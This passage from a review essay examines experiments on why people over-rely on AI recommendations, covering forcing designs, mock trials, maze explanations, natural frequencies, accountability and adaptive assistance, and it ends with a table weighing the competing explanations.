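The forcing designs reduced over-reliance. Participants followed the wrong recommendation 48% of the time, compared with 64% when it appeared immediately. But they still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

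Their overall accuracy barely improved, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the recommendation at once. Losing 5 points on three quarters of the meals nearly cancels a gain of 19 points on the other quarter. A hospital would have to decide whether the errors prevented were worse than the errors added.

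Buçinca and colleagues report that people disliked the designs that helped them most, but the difference in ratings was small. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a gap that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs more complex, and higher ratings of trust and preference went with worse performance when the AI was wrong.

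The benefit may also depend on how much someone enjoys thinking hard, which psychologists call *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, people who scored high on this trait chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For the others, the figures were 6% and 3%. But both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing the right ingredient, so the evidence for unequal benefits depends on the stricter measure of getting both choices right.

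The three forcing designs did about equally well. If anchoring on the AI's answer were the whole problem, people who had to commit to their own answer first would be expected to do best. The similar results fit better with a failure of attention, since any interruption might make people look at the plate again. But anchoring could also explain them, because people who wait 30 seconds may form their own answer, and people who never click the button to see the AI's answer cannot be misled by it. Each design also had too few participants to rule out moderate differences.

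#### The mock trials

The mock-trial experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* test anchoring more clearly, because the two groups can be compared after both have seen the AI's assessment. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read written testimonies about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI's assessments matched the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

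In that last case, 66% of the people who judged first gave the verdict that the testimonies supported. After they saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change their verdict, only 43% did. Among people who saw the assessment from the start, 34% gave that verdict at the same step. The difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. Of those who judged first, 31% gave the right final verdict in all three, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

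Judging first therefore improved people's first answers but did not measurably improve their final ones. This is evidence against a large anchoring effect, at least in this task, although the experiments could have missed a small one.

Few participants fully accepted the AI's wrong verdict. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did, while 67 chose "medium", halfway between the testimonies and the AI's verdict. Choosing "medium" looks more like giving the AI some weight than deferring to it. It may have been sensible, since the AI had been right in both earlier cases and nobody had told participants how accurate it was.

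Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first, with the AI giving a second opinion and another person or a committee settling disagreements. Their results especially support having someone else settle disagreements, because the independent first judgement was more accurate and a committee could still see it after the original judge had abandoned it.

AI-second advice also has drawbacks. Mikhaylova and colleagues note that it is known to produce under-reliance when used alone. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 study of medical diagnosis by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, in which people who diagnosed first sometimes clung to their own answer when the AI contradicted it and sometimes came to trust the AI too much when it confirmed their answer. In that study, AI-first advice improved accuracy but misled people more when it was wrong.

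### Making the recommendation cheaper to check

If people skip checks that seem to take more effort than they are worth, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking easier, and people should check more when the stakes are higher. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested both predictions in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

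With easy mazes, people who saw the AI's explanation accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only its answer, but with harder mazes the explanation reduced over-reliance. Suppose an easy maze takes ten seconds to solve and the explanation takes just as long to check. The explanation then saves no effort. If a harder maze takes two minutes to solve and the explanation still takes ten seconds to check, many more people will find checking worthwhile.

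Two of the studies varied the explanation, and over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow. In another, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. The last study measured how much money people thought an explanation was worth, and they valued it more when it was easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

If a bonus reduces over-reliance, at least some people must have suspected that the AI could be wrong but decided that, without it, checking wasn't worth the effort. Someone convinced that the AI is right would expect to gain nothing by checking, however large the bonus. This also supports the earlier suspicion that laboratory experiments with trivial stakes exaggerate how often people skip checks.

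#### Explanations that do not help

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations often failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because using them took about as much effort as doing the task. In one of their examples, people answered a question about a passage, and reading the AI's written explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage itself.

They say the same of explanations that break a meal down into its ingredients, but this is less convincing for Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, where the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the ingredient highest in carbohydrates was missing from the list, and participants could have noticed this by comparing the list with the photograph. That check seems fairly easy, yet they named the right ingredient only 8% of the time, so making a check easy may not help people who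 don't know what to look for.

Other explanations seem to have made over-reliance worse. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Mohammad Hosein Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the areas behind the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right but tended to promote over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists seem to have concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive. The result is plausible, though, because a heatmap shows where the software found something suspicious but not whether it is a tumour.

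A 2023 study by Mor Vered and colleagues also found that explanations can strengthen unwarranted trust. The effort of checking cannot fully explain this, because people who find an explanation too laborious to use should ignore it and over-rely as much as before. For over-reliance to increase, the explanation must have some other effect, such as making the system look competent. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence without evaluating what it says.

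### Helping people combine the evidence

If people neglect base rates because they find the calculation hard, a format that simplifies it should help. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed replacing percentages with *natural frequencies*, counts of cases that reflect the base rate. In the earlier tumour example, a doctor would learn that the system flags 45 patients with a tumour and 95 without, instead of working this out from the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate.

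Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reported that this format improves Bayesian reasoning without any instruction. This supports the weighting explanation, because both formats give people the base rate and leave them nothing further to look up. But they studied people reasoning without AI. Shiye Cao and colleagues have since explored using the format to communicate a model's confidence. Mikhaylova and colleagues count that work among the studies mentioned earlier, in which people's confidence fell but their reliance did not.

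#### A calculator for the posterior

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that calculates the posterior probability for the user. On the first screen, a doctor reads the case, chooses the more likely answer and states its probability, from 50% to 100%. The second screen shows the system's recommendation with its recall and false-positive rate, and the third shows the posterior. A slider lets her see how a different prior would change the result.

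Suppose she chooses "no tumour" at 95%, and the system, with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, says "tumour". The third screen would put the probability of a tumour at 32%. If she moved her prior for a tumour from 5% to 10%, the result would rise to 50%. The slider could show her whether she can safely accept the recommendation without worrying about the prior.

Users of the interface estimate how likely the outcome is, whereas participants in most experiments rate how confident they feel. Mikhaylova and colleagues consider this difference essential because someone can become less confident in weak evidence without moving her estimate any closer to the base rate.

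The interface is not yet a proven remedy. The 2025 paper that describes it proposes developing and testing a prototype and reports no results from users, and the summary of Mikhaylova and colleagues' 2026 paper also describes a prototype rather than a trial. The calculation is accurate only if the prior is. A doctor who neglects the base rate and enters 50% as the prior will get 90%, the same mistaken answer she would have reached without help.

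The design could also encourage double counting. The first screen shows the image that the system will assess, so the doctor's "prior" may already include her own reading of it. In the earlier example, where the doctor and the system make many of the same mistakes, she would enter 50% after reading the scan and the calculator would return 90%, although the right answer is 55%. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment seem to have made this error without a calculator. The interface would need to use the system's recall and false-positive rate among patients for whom doctors had made the same finding to avoid it.

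A trial would also have to separate the effect of the calculation from the effect of the order of advice, since users state a probability before they see the recommendation. One group could state a probability and then see the recommendation, another could also see the recall and false-positive rate, and a third could see the posterior as well. If only the third group improved, the difficulty would probably lie in combining the numbers.

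### Making people answer for the decision

If carelessness causes over-reliance, telling people they will have to justify their decisions should make them check more carefully. Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested this. According to a summary by Jovchevski and colleagues, people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, but those accountable only for the tracking part of the task did not. Accountability therefore seems to work by directing attention to particular tasks rather than by making people more diligent in general.

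The effect may not be reliable. In *Check the box!*, the hiring experiment described earlier, emphasising responsibility did not measurably change how thoroughly people verified the system's advice.

Over-reliance also depends on which decisions people have to justify. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that many organisations require staff to justify departing from the system's recommendation, which makes it harder to disagree. RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, is an example. Officials see its rating and then confirm or modify it, and a different person has to validate any modification. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

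Most of the ratings may be reasonable. But if officials follow bad ones, asking them to think harder may achieve little while confirming a rating is much easier than changing it. The organisation could instead require a reason for every decision, or have a second person review a random sample of confirmations.

### Giving people reasons to doubt the advice

If people trust a system too much, seeing its mistakes should make them rely on it less. In a 2022 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors from over-reliance than people who saw its strengths first, but they also underestimated what it could do. This suggests that early experience changes how much people trust a system overall, without necessarily teaching them when to trust it.

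Knowledge of the subject may be more useful. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds. Those with specific training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice, though they may have differed from the others in other ways. However, an experiment by Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns also found that giving non-experts relevant knowledge made them rely less on wrong predictions. Someone who knows more about wounds learns more from looking at one, so these results fit the cost-benefit account of checking at least as well as they fit overtrust.

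A little knowledge of AI may increase over-reliance. In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to avoid it, those with moderate knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those with extensive knowledge were the most balanced. A short course could therefore move staff from avoiding AI to over-relying on it, although the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

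Showing the system's uncertainty gives people a reason to doubt a particular recommendation. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite other studies in which such indicators did change over-reliance. But an unreliable figure, which is a particular risk with language models, could give people false confidence in a wrong answer.

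#### Questions and explicit counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two tools that deliberately slow the user down. *Reflection Machines* show the user questions about a recommendation, such as why the system made it, what else could explain the symptoms, and what the system may have overlooked. In a hospital, they might also flag that a patient is unusual. *Defeaters* explicitly warn that a recommendation may be unreliable, and the user has to evaluate the recommendation against other evidence before deciding.

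The tools address different failures. A question might be enough for a doctor who has not looked at the patient's history, but one who has looked and still defers needs a defeater, a reason to trust the system less in this case. For the loan officer in Jovchevski and colleagues' example, the defeater could be that the system's data included few applicants with irregular incomes. This is more specific than the word "Verify", which made no measurable difference when Skitka displayed it with every instruction.

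One objection is that users might defer to a Reflection Machine just as they defer to the original system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it gives users questions, not factual claims that could be wrong. This reply is only partly convincing, because a question about one unusual symptom can distract a doctor from another, and telling her that a patient is unusual is a factual claim.

Defeaters have a similar weakness, since users may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. Users may also stop reading warnings that are too frequent. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend such tools only for tasks without severe time pressure. A fair test would measure how often people reject good advice as well as bad, and include cases where the system is wrong but no warning appears.

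### Adapting the help to the person

A remedy that makes everyone more sceptical will harm people who already rely too little. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 adapting AI assistance to each person's past rate of over-reliance. Mikhaylova and colleagues list this among several attempts to change when or how people see a recommendation based on their past use of the system. For example, someone who often accepts wrong advice might have to answer before seeing the recommendation, while others could see it at once.

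This works only if past over-reliance predicts future over-reliance. If over-reliance depends mostly on the case, as Mikhaylova and colleagues' reanalysis of forensic decisions suggests it may, a person's record will be a poor guide. Chance also makes a short record unreliable. A doctor who has a 50% chance of accepting each wrong recommendation will accept between three and seven out of ten about 90% of the time. If the system is wrong in one case in 20, observing ten errors takes about 200 cases, and someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. A court would rarely have that information.

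In 2023, Shuai Ma and colleagues proposed an alternative that compares how likely the person and the system are to be right on similar cases. It targets the large discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues found, because it could lead a radiologist to trust herself on scans with implants and the system on the others. It also needs confirmed outcomes, and a second model to make the comparison.

### Which explanations the results favour

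| Remedy | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding, waiting or clicking first | Less over-reliance, no better accuracy overall | Fits both a failure to check and anchoring |
| Judging before seeing the AI in a mock trial | No measurable change in final verdicts | Counts against strong anchoring |
| Easier checks and higher bonuses | Less over-reliance | Favours a failure to check |
| Accountability for accuracy | Fewer errors, but no more checking in a hiring task | Weakly favours a failure to check |
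| Explanations that are hard to verify | No change, or more acceptance of wrong advice | An increase favours overtrust |
| Seeing the system's weaknesses first | Fewer errors, but people underrate the system | Fits overtrust and anchoring on a first impression |
| Natural frequencies | Better Bayesian reasoning without AI | Favours wrong weighting |

The evidence is strongest for a failure to check, mainly because Vasconcelos and colleagues separately varied the effort and the benefit of checking, and over-reliance responded to both. This doesn't mean that failing to check is the most common cause. Experimenters can easily change a bonus or the difficulty of a maze, but it is much harder to change how far someone trusts a system without also changing what they pay attention to. The weighting explanation has had the least direct testing, since the remedy designed for it has no results yet.

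Several causes may also operate in the same person. Someone who trusts a system more will think it less likely to be wrong and so see less point in checking. A bonus might get her to look at the evidence, but she could still give it too little weight.

Most of these results come from non-experts. The experiments on meals, mock trials and mazes had about 1,340 participants, none of whom was doing professional work. Agudo and colleagues defend using lay participants by citing earlier research in which professionals behaved similarly, but judges often overrule their risk scores, which is a reason for doubt. Health professionals took part in the studies of heatmaps, wound care and the order of diagnosis. None of those three studies varied the effort needed to check the recommendation or the reward for a correct answer, so researchers have hardly tested the best-supported explanation on experts.
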